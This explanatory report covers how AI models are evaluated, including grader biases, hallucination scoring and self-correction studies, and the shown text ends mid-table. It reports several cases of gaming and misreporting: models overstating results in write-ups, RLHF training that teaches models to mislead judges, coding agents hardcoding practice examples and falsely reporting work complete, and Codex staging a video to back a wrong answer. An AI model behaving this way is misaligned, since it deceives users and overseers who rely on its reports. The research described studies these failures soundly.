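For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

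Testing a training method takes an experiment that costs money and gives a noisy answer, whereas a proof can quickly be checked as right or wrong, so a model can try far fewer ideas for training methods. The low scores fit the idea that success depends on cheap, exact checking. But this was one task, and the models were older than the one that produced the October mathematics results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

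The human standard was also demanding. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and presumably many other researchers had spent time and money on ideas that didn't. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. Without results from people attempting the same task, we can't tell from the 15% figure how far the model was from ordinary professional ability.

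Two newer models did better, but their training data included the human method. Because of this temporal contamination, described earlier, their higher scores aren't evidence that they were more inventive. They also didn't fully solve the task, even with a working method in their training data, so part of the difficulty must lie in implementing a method. Some of what the older models lacked may therefore have been engineering skill rather than new ideas.

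## Why do plausible answers earn marks, and when do they fail the task?

A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however well written it is. Most work has no such checker, so people or other models have to judge a report or a travel plan partly by how it looks. Training makes language models very good at producing text that looks right, and many graders give marks for looking right. Those marks are most misleading on tasks with many requirements, where an answer can meet nearly all of them and still be useless to the person who asked.

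### How training produces fluency

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to reduce

loss = −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

This formula has no term for truth. A model still learns many true things because the likely continuation of a text is usually the correct one. For example, most texts that mention the boiling point of water state it correctly.

A model can give a plausible but false answer about rarely mentioned facts such as birthdays, because it can learn what a birthday looks like without learning whose it is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were real dates in the requested format, but they were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

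Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and use the model as a classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text, and that there are far more false statements to choose from than true ones. Then

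share of false statements it writes ≥ about 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

For birthdays that appear nowhere in training, the classifier can do little better than guess. It misclassifies about half of the statements, so nearly all the birthdays the model generates will be wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pre-training alone does little to teach that.

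Models sometimes give fluent wrong answers even when they aren't missing any facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds the one D.

Post-training on human preferences rewards something different. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, commonly with the formula

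P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score for an answer. They then train the language model to write answers with a high r. Raters usually prefer correct answers, so this tends to improve accuracy. But they also respond to length, tone and layout, which are much easier to see than a subtle mistake, and r picks up anything that helps to predict their choices. Prasann Singhal and colleagues tested how far length alone could go in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They rewarded models only for writing longer answers, and this reproduced most of the apparent gain from preference training.

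Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a more worrying effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained on human preferences, people approved more of its answers, although it had not become more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading test and by 18 on programming problems. The judges had between three and ten minutes for each answer. They might have caught more of the errors with more time, but many real users are also in a hurry.

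Training on checkable outcomes removes much of the reward for merely looking right. If a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a well-written wrong solution earns nothing. This is probably one reason why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. But the program checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach it still earns full reward. "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Most business reports have no such check.

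### What each grader lets through

Multiple-choice scoring ignores wording, because the model only has to pick a letter, but it still rewards lucky guesses and elimination. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%. The options can also give the answer away. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur and colleagues showed models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models beat a strategy of always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points.

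Preference votes are much more sensitive to style. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang recalculated Chatbot Arena ratings with the length and formatting of each answer as extra variables. Length had by far the largest effect of these. GPT-4o mini fell in the corrected ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction may go too far, because longer answers are sometimes more helpful.

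A model judge costs less than thousands of human voters and tends to favour similar answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Zheng's team also padded answers by repeating a list in different words. Two older judges chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time. In ordinary use, however, GPT-4 judges still strongly favoured longer answers. When Yann Dubois and colleagues had one model answer the same questions briefly and then at length, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%.

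Newer judges are presumably stricter, but they still make mistakes. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on a day's work in a simulated office, uses one language model to grade every check. When human reviewers found errors in its grading, it had been too lenient, so the published pass rates may be too high. The reviewers and the judge agreed 93.6% of the time on most types of check, but only 81.7% of the time on those about keeping confidences, where the right answer depends more on judgement.

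Training against a model judge may also produce a model that suits the judge better than the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects this of GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

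Rubrics divide a task into items and add up the marks, so the total measures progress but doesn't reliably show whether the task is finished. Stripe, a payments company, tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. Some rubrics also include explicit marks for appearance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) grades long office projects on verifiable success, analytical quality and presentation. Clients do care about presentation, but someone who sees only the combined score can't tell whether a model's analysis or its slides improved.

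Program tests check what code does, not how it reads, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of. When Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold in 2023, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Tests can also miss damage elsewhere in a program. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) simulated a user who gave an agent vague instructions for fixing a bug. The agent fixed the bug but also rewrote other code and broke ten tests that had passed before. A grader that ran only the tests for the bug would have given full marks. This was a single run with an older, small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. An agent that deliberately games its tests, as described earlier, is even harder to catch.

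### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a chance p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, giving that answer earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even for an unknown birthday, where p is about 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

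p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. So a guess beats "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One always guesses, and the other admits when it doesn't know.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
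|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |

The models have exactly the same knowledge, but under ordinary scoring the one that guesses appears 12 points better. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact. They think adding a few special tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) won't help much, because developers will still compete on the well-known benchmarks. They want those benchmarks to change their scoring.

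Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe Artificial Analysis's attempt at a benchmark that does penalise errors. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is then

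incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions.

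Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's newest models in November. The other three figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
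| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that guesses most in the table, also has the second-highest accuracy on this benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A user who can check the answers may prefer it to a more cautious model. The rate also doesn't distinguish guesses from confident mistakes.

From these figures, the guessing incentive seems to be only part of the explanation. The leading developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates differ by a factor of about 15. The arithmetic behind the incentive is right, and a developer who trains only for accuracy will get a model that guesses. But Google's low rates suggest that a developer can train a model that declines questions and still ranks high on the leaderboards.

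Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. A wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the formula above. In November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got nearly half of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with 36% accuracy. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused to answer anything would have come fourth out of 36.

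### Meeting every requirement at once

On a factual question an answer can go wrong in one place. A trip or a software project can go wrong in many places, and constraint satisfaction means getting all of them right together. As with the moves in Tower of Hanoi, a model that meets each of k independent requirements with probability p meets all of them with probability

p^k

If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Under a rubric that gives equal marks for each requirement, the same work would score 95% on average.

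Real requirements are rarely independent. A model that understands a job tends to get most of it right, and one misunderstanding can spoil several parts. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model meets every requirement on the easy tasks and 90% of them on the hard ones. The average is still 95%, but the model now completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. In the extreme case, it meets every requirement on 95% of tasks and none on the rest, so it completes 95% of tasks.

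Requirements can also conflict. A better hotel uses up the budget for the flight, and a security rule may break a feature that users asked for. At worst, a model could miss exactly one of the 20 requirements on every task, meeting 95% of requirements but completing no tasks. An average of 95% on 20 requirements is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 95%, so evaluators have to count the finished tasks to find the actual rate.

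### Travel plans and stacks of blocks

TravelPlanner, which Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can plan a trip of several days from a user's request. The model has to choose the transport, meals, attractions and places to stay from a database. The plan must respect the user's stated limits, such as the budget, and eight common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of 1,000 test requests.

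When the researchers supplied all the necessary information, so that GPT-4 only had to plan, this rose to 4.4%. Its plans met 80.6% of the common-sense requirements, but only 15.2% of plans met all eight. If each requirement were met 80.6% of the time, independently of the others, 17.8% of plans would meet all eight, which is close to the actual figure. This doesn't prove that the requirements were independent, because some were harder than others, and independent requirements of unequal difficulty would give less than 17.8%.

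Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had been arguing that such failures were to be expected. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that language models retrieve something like a plan from memory and cannot check whether it works. They recommended using models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them. Some of their best evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, but almost none when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with unrelated words. The new names left the logic unchanged, so a system that was searching through the possible moves should have done about as well.

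The strong form of this claim does not hold for later models. Kambhampati's own group found in September 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set with longer solutions. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but less than in earlier studies.

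The advice to use separate programs has held up better. Also in 2024, Yilun Hao and colleagues had a language model translate TravelPlanner requests into formal constraints, then used a solver to search for a plan. This method produced acceptable plans for more than 90% of requests. The models of the time could evidently understand what a traveller wanted, and their main difficulty was finding a plan that met every requirement.

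More recent tests combine many duties with changing circumstances. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour working day at each of 56 companies, with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. New events arrive during the day, and a project needs contributions that only colleagues can make. The agent succeeds only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. With 56 days, Fable's score has a margin of error of about ±12 points, but even the lower end of that range would have seemed very high for such a strict test two years ago.

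### Assignments in a simulated software company

Software assignments have produced lower figures. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, gave coding agents 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. An agent starts with a short handoff note in a simulated company and has to find out what the software should do from 26 colleagues and workplace records. It has eight hours, and the official solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). An assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass.

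| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The old code fails the new tests, which the finished work should pass. The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent an average of zero messages to its colleagues and learned about 2% of what they knew.

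To test whether the agents were failing because they didn't know what to build, the researchers gave two of them the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of tests passed rose to almost 79%, but it still completed only eight assignments. If success on each requirement were independent, the earlier rates of 63% for tests and 8% for assignments would imply five or six requirements per assignment, and the higher test rate should have raised completions to about 27%. Most assignments apparently contain at least one requirement that the agent fails even when it has everything in writing. Some of these failures could be due to faulty tests, as in SWE-bench Pro, because a single unfair test can make an assignment impossible.

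Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that when a colleague asked it to wait, it often didn't ask again (153 of 450 cases). It also failed to meet some requirements it had learned about, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. Of 826 requirements that it reported as done, 255 failed their tests.

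GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and real ones might be more or less forthcoming. GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour, so the breakdown by cause is less certain than the completion rates. The 8% result shows that the agents can't do these jobs alone, but comparing them with people would require knowing how many of the assignments an experienced programmer could complete in eight hours under the same rules.

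Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a rather different result in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a site for freelance work, for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, did much better with more complete requirements. It finished 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements in writing from the start.

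The number of requirements may account for part of the difference between 67% and 8%. The Upwork tasks have about five requirements each. If the requirements were independent, a 67% completion rate would mean that GPT-6 Astra met each one about 92% of the time, and at that rate it would complete only 21% of tasks with 20 requirements. But it passed far fewer than 92% of the individual tests in SWE-CoWork, even when given complete requirements, so the individual parts of those assignments must also have been harder. Neither figure is a general completion rate for coding agents, because the rate depends heavily on how big the job is and how much of it is written down.

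### Software that looks finished

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how far clients can trust the demonstration they usually see before accepting a piece of software. They had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For most tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases to practise on. The researchers then ran the finished product on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

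When a builder had to create an agent from nothing, good results on the examples were a poor guide to results on the hidden cases. Eleven of these agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. The best builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 on the hidden cases across the ten creation tasks.

Some of that drop must have occurred because the hidden cases required more. Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison because their practice and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the builder had to improve a working agent's benchmark score. The researchers selected the versions with the best practice scores, which gained 13.1 points on the practice cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. This selection meant that luck inflated the 13.1 somewhat, but case-specific shortcuts also contributed.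 Two builders wrote rules that recognised the practice tasks by keyword, and their products did worse than the original agent on hidden cases.

The code had to be run to find out whether it worked. A model judge reviewed the source code of the newly created agents, excluding those from the weakest builder, and gave nearly the same average score to code that scored zero in use (44.2) as to code that scored above zero (45.8). Of 270 runs on hidden cases, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Other failures were less obvious. One product was supposed to produce five kinds of output but left four of them empty on every hidden case and reported that its work was complete.

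The builders' own reports were more accurate than this might suggest. The records contradicted a claim in six of 42 final reports on creation tasks and three of 19 on improvement tasks. All nine of these reports said the work was complete. Reports that admitted partial failure were more trustworthy, since the records contradicted none of them.

The builders were GPT-5.6 Sol and other models that came before GPT-6, so newer ones may do better. The results also varied a lot between attempts. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts under the same conditions, and most of the study's comparisons have only one attempt per builder and task. That makes its ranking of models unreliable, but a drop from above 90 to about 10 across eleven products is too large to be chance.

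### What partial work is worth

All-or-nothing scoring can make useful work look worthless. Faisal points out that an agent that passes 63% of the tests can still be valuable in a team where humans do the coordinating. A programmer who would need ten days for an assignment might spend two days checking the agent's version and four finishing it, saving four days on an assignment that SWE-CoWork counts as a failure.

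The saving depends on how easy it is to find what is wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer danluu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and made a video that seemed to show the feature working before that change and broken after it. When he tried this by hand, he found Codex had built an artificial setup to produce the video. Its next answer was correct, and he still thought the agent had saved him a lot of time.

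He found the fabrication because he knew how to run the software himself. Someone without that skill would have had a convincing video and the wrong answer. Partial work is also worth less when the missing part is hard to add later, or when people will use the result before anyone checks it. A travel plan with an unsuitable restaurant may be easy to fix, but if the only affordable flight leaves before the conference ends, the traveller has to start again.

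## Can models find and repair their own mistakes?

The engineer discovered that Codex had staged its video when he ran the software himself. If Codex had found the fault first, he could have trusted its answer with much less checking. Models can already correct some of their own errors, but they also change answers that were right. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show either.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

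Self-correction has three parts. Suppose a model plans a trip to a conference that ends on Friday, but chooses a return flight on Thursday. It has to notice that the plan doesn't work, trace the problem to the flight rather than, say, the hotel, and find another flight that fits the budget.

A model can also fix an error it hasn't detected, by redoing the task. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but it fixed 29% of them when asked to check and correct its work. GPT-3.5 identified 82% and fixed 27%. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent abilities. That may be true, but the detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may have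 scored higher than Claude simply because it was more likely to call any solution wrong.

In 2023, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that the models of the time were poor at finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often fix it once someone pointed it out. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models mainly failed to detect errors while writing, but even with the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Giving a model the wrong location may be worse than giving it none. When Li supplied each model's own guess about where its error was, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%.

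Revision is intrinsic if the model has only the question and its own earlier work. Outside feedback adds new information, such as a test result, an error message from a proof checker or a client's complaint. An agent that writes and runs its own tests falls between the two, because it chose the tests but the results are new to it.

### Counting both kinds of change

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones, so

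accuracy after = accuracy before + share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted both kinds of change for five models that revised their answers without outside feedback. Their benchmarks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and a set of logical satisfiability problems, in which the model must find a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions.

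| Model and benchmark | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | +12.75 | −13.25 | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | +32.5 | −2.1 | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | +4.0 | −2.9 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, satisfiability | 97.0% | +3.0 | 0 | 100% |

On the multiple-choice questions, 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed from wrong to right or the reverse, but its accuracy barely changed because the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. Mistral Large started from about the same accuracy on the satisfiability problems and almost doubled it.

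It helps to express the changes as rates. Let a be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and d the share of right answers that it damages. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong. For Mistral Large on satisfiability problems, the rates were 50% and 6%.

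Revision raises accuracy only if a is below r / (r + d), the point at which the change is zero. A model that repairs 30% of its errors and damages 5% of its correct answers gains 16 points if it starts at 40%, breaks even at about 86%, and loses more than three points if it starts at 95%. A strong model has few errors to repair and many correct answers to damage, so revision can lower its score even if it is six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a correct one.

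Zhang measured these rates for 29 open models. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Zhang also tried five instructions for reconsidering an answer on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed the model to switch its answer mostly lowered it further, perhaps because a request to reconsider often suggests that the first answer was wrong.

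### Why easily checked answers help

A very small satisfiability problem might ask for values of A, B and C that make this statement true:

(A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

Suppose a model answers that all three variables are true. It checks the conditions one at a time and finds that the third fails. It can then make C false and check again, and all three conditions now hold. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to search, but checking any one of them still takes a single pass through the conditions.

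The check detects the error and narrows it down to the variables in the failed condition. It also protects right answers, because they pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on satisfiability without making any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice BBEH, however, it had made more than a third of its right answers wrong. Many multiple-choice questions have no comparable check. The model can only work through them again with the same knowledge, and if it reaches a different answer, it may have no good way to tell which is right.

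A wrong answer can be hard to repair even when it is easy to check. Mistral Large failed to correct half of its wrong answers to satisfiability problems. A change that fixes one condition can break another, which is part of why meeting all the conditions is much harder than meeting most of them.

To see whether this explanation holds more widely, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily someone could check the answers to each BBEH sub-task. Sub-tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (a correlation of 0.65). Movie recommendation, which scored low for both checking and reasoning, gained little or nothing. The ratings came from models and the sub-tasks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The explanation also fits results on Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words at once and a clue is rarely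 simply right or wrong. When asked to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### A second look or a second try?

Jie Huang and colleagues started much of the current debate with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They pointed out that some earlier studies had used the answer key to stop a model revising once its answer was right, so it could never spoil a right answer. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research in 2024 and found little good evidence that prompting alone produces self-correction in general tasks. The successes mostly involved reliable outside feedback, large-scale training for correction, or tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

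When revision raises a model's score, the gain may come only from having a second try. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied this with an open-ended task. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply four trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying from similar published tests. Three of the eight also judged all the questions. Each model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

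The judges had already told the model which questions had failed, so this was not fully intrinsic revision. The accepted questions also stayed as they were, so the pass rate could only rise. If each rejected question had simply had a fresh 23% chance of success, the final rate would have been

0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230 = 40.7%

which is close to the 44.1% that the models reached. This calculation treats all the tasks as equally difficult. There were two versions of the task, and the results differed between them. When the models had to invent questions, they reached 28.1%, against about 31% for fresh attempts. When they could look for existing trick questions outside the published tests, they reached 60.2%, against about 49%. Reflection therefore seems to have added something when the models were choosing from known material, but nothing noticeable when they had to invent.

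When a second attempt failed, 85% of the time it failed in the same way as the first. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The ten-point difference is reasonable evidence that models get stuck on particular faults, such as copying a well-known question after being told not to. The judges were also fallible, and agreed only moderately with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.54).

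*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. On a four-option mathematics benchmark, none of the five models did better by revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. Human crowdworkers improved from 83% to 88% on the same task. The models could detect some of their errors, since they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones.

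The researchers then told each model only whether its answer was right, to separate detecting errors from repairing them. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%, so they must often have kept an answer they had been told was wrong or switched to another plausible but wrong one. Much of the benefit of the feedback came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time.

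Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. This seems too strong. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so the same argument implies that people couldn't improve by thinking again, but they did. Checking a list of logical conditions adds no outside information, but it reveals consequences the model hadn't worked out. The experiments are more persuasive than the theory, and the researchers report the same pattern for the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

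### Mistakes under another name

A model may have the knowledge to fix an error and still not use it on its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same wrong statement either in the model's own reply or in a message from the user. The "blind spot" is

1 − (success when the error is the model's) / (success when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own reply. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so those models evidently could correct many of the errors but usually continued without doing so.

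However, Tsui had inserted these errors, and some were as obvious as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in normal use, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Attributing errors to someone else therefore helps with only a small share of real mistakes. The models may be unable to recognise most of the others, whoever made them.

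Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the label more finely. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the best label produced a statistically significant increase, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in the share of replies that openly rejected the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, that share rose from 0% to 87% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so drawing attention to the claim doesn't fully explain the effect.

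Relabelling affected the final answers much less than it affected how often the models flagged the error. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the false claim, so a model that rarely flagged errors could still often avoid them. Each comparison used only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had previously left the error uncorrected. Some reasoning models had little to gain from relabelling. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error every time under every label, and the open model gpt-oss-20B already did so 77% of the time without relabelling.

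*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often a model recovers from an error silently. The researchers made one step in a correct solution wrong and had the model continue from there. It openly corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28%. Counting only phrases like "wait, that's wrong" would have missed most of the recoveries.

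### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often continue writing after they have found an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this in eight open models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 solutions from each model. The researchers used another model to mark each point where a possible answer appeared, and called the text between consecutive answers a "reflection". More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

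The 2% figure is easy to misread, because a reflection that follows a right answer can't correct anything. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection adds three points, the model has fixed a net 15% of its wrong answers, although almost all of its reflections changed nothing. In the study, the text after the first answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. In many settings that gain is too small to justify the extra tokens, but it may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences.

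Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the later ones, and found that the later ones spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. For Qwen3-32B on AIME competition problems, the figures were 13.0% and 7.1%. These percentages exclude every case in which both solutions were right, so they can't be used as the damage and repair rates in the formula above. The model may also consider a later solution and then reject it, which could explain why Kang and colleagues saw accuracy rise by the final answer.

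Neither study counts corrections made before the first answer, which may be most of the corrections a reasoning model makes. For example, a model might add up a column wrongly, notice that the total is too large and fix it before answering. This correction raises a, the accuracy before revision, but is not counted in r. The remaining errors are ones the model failed to catch, so they are probably harder for it to find. A second pass can therefore add little even if the model corrects itself well.

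The results for Gemini 3 Pro fit this explanation, because it gained only about a point on each form of BBEH. Li similarly proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In Li's data, the strongest model fixed 17% of its errors, while the two weaker ones fixed 27% and 29%. But the 17% is five errors out of 30, so chance could explain the difference.

More recent models still show both problems. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words or phrases through pictures, positions and similar sounds. They compared the first answer in each model's visible reasoning with its final answer. The table gives four of the results.

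| Model | First answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Final answer right |
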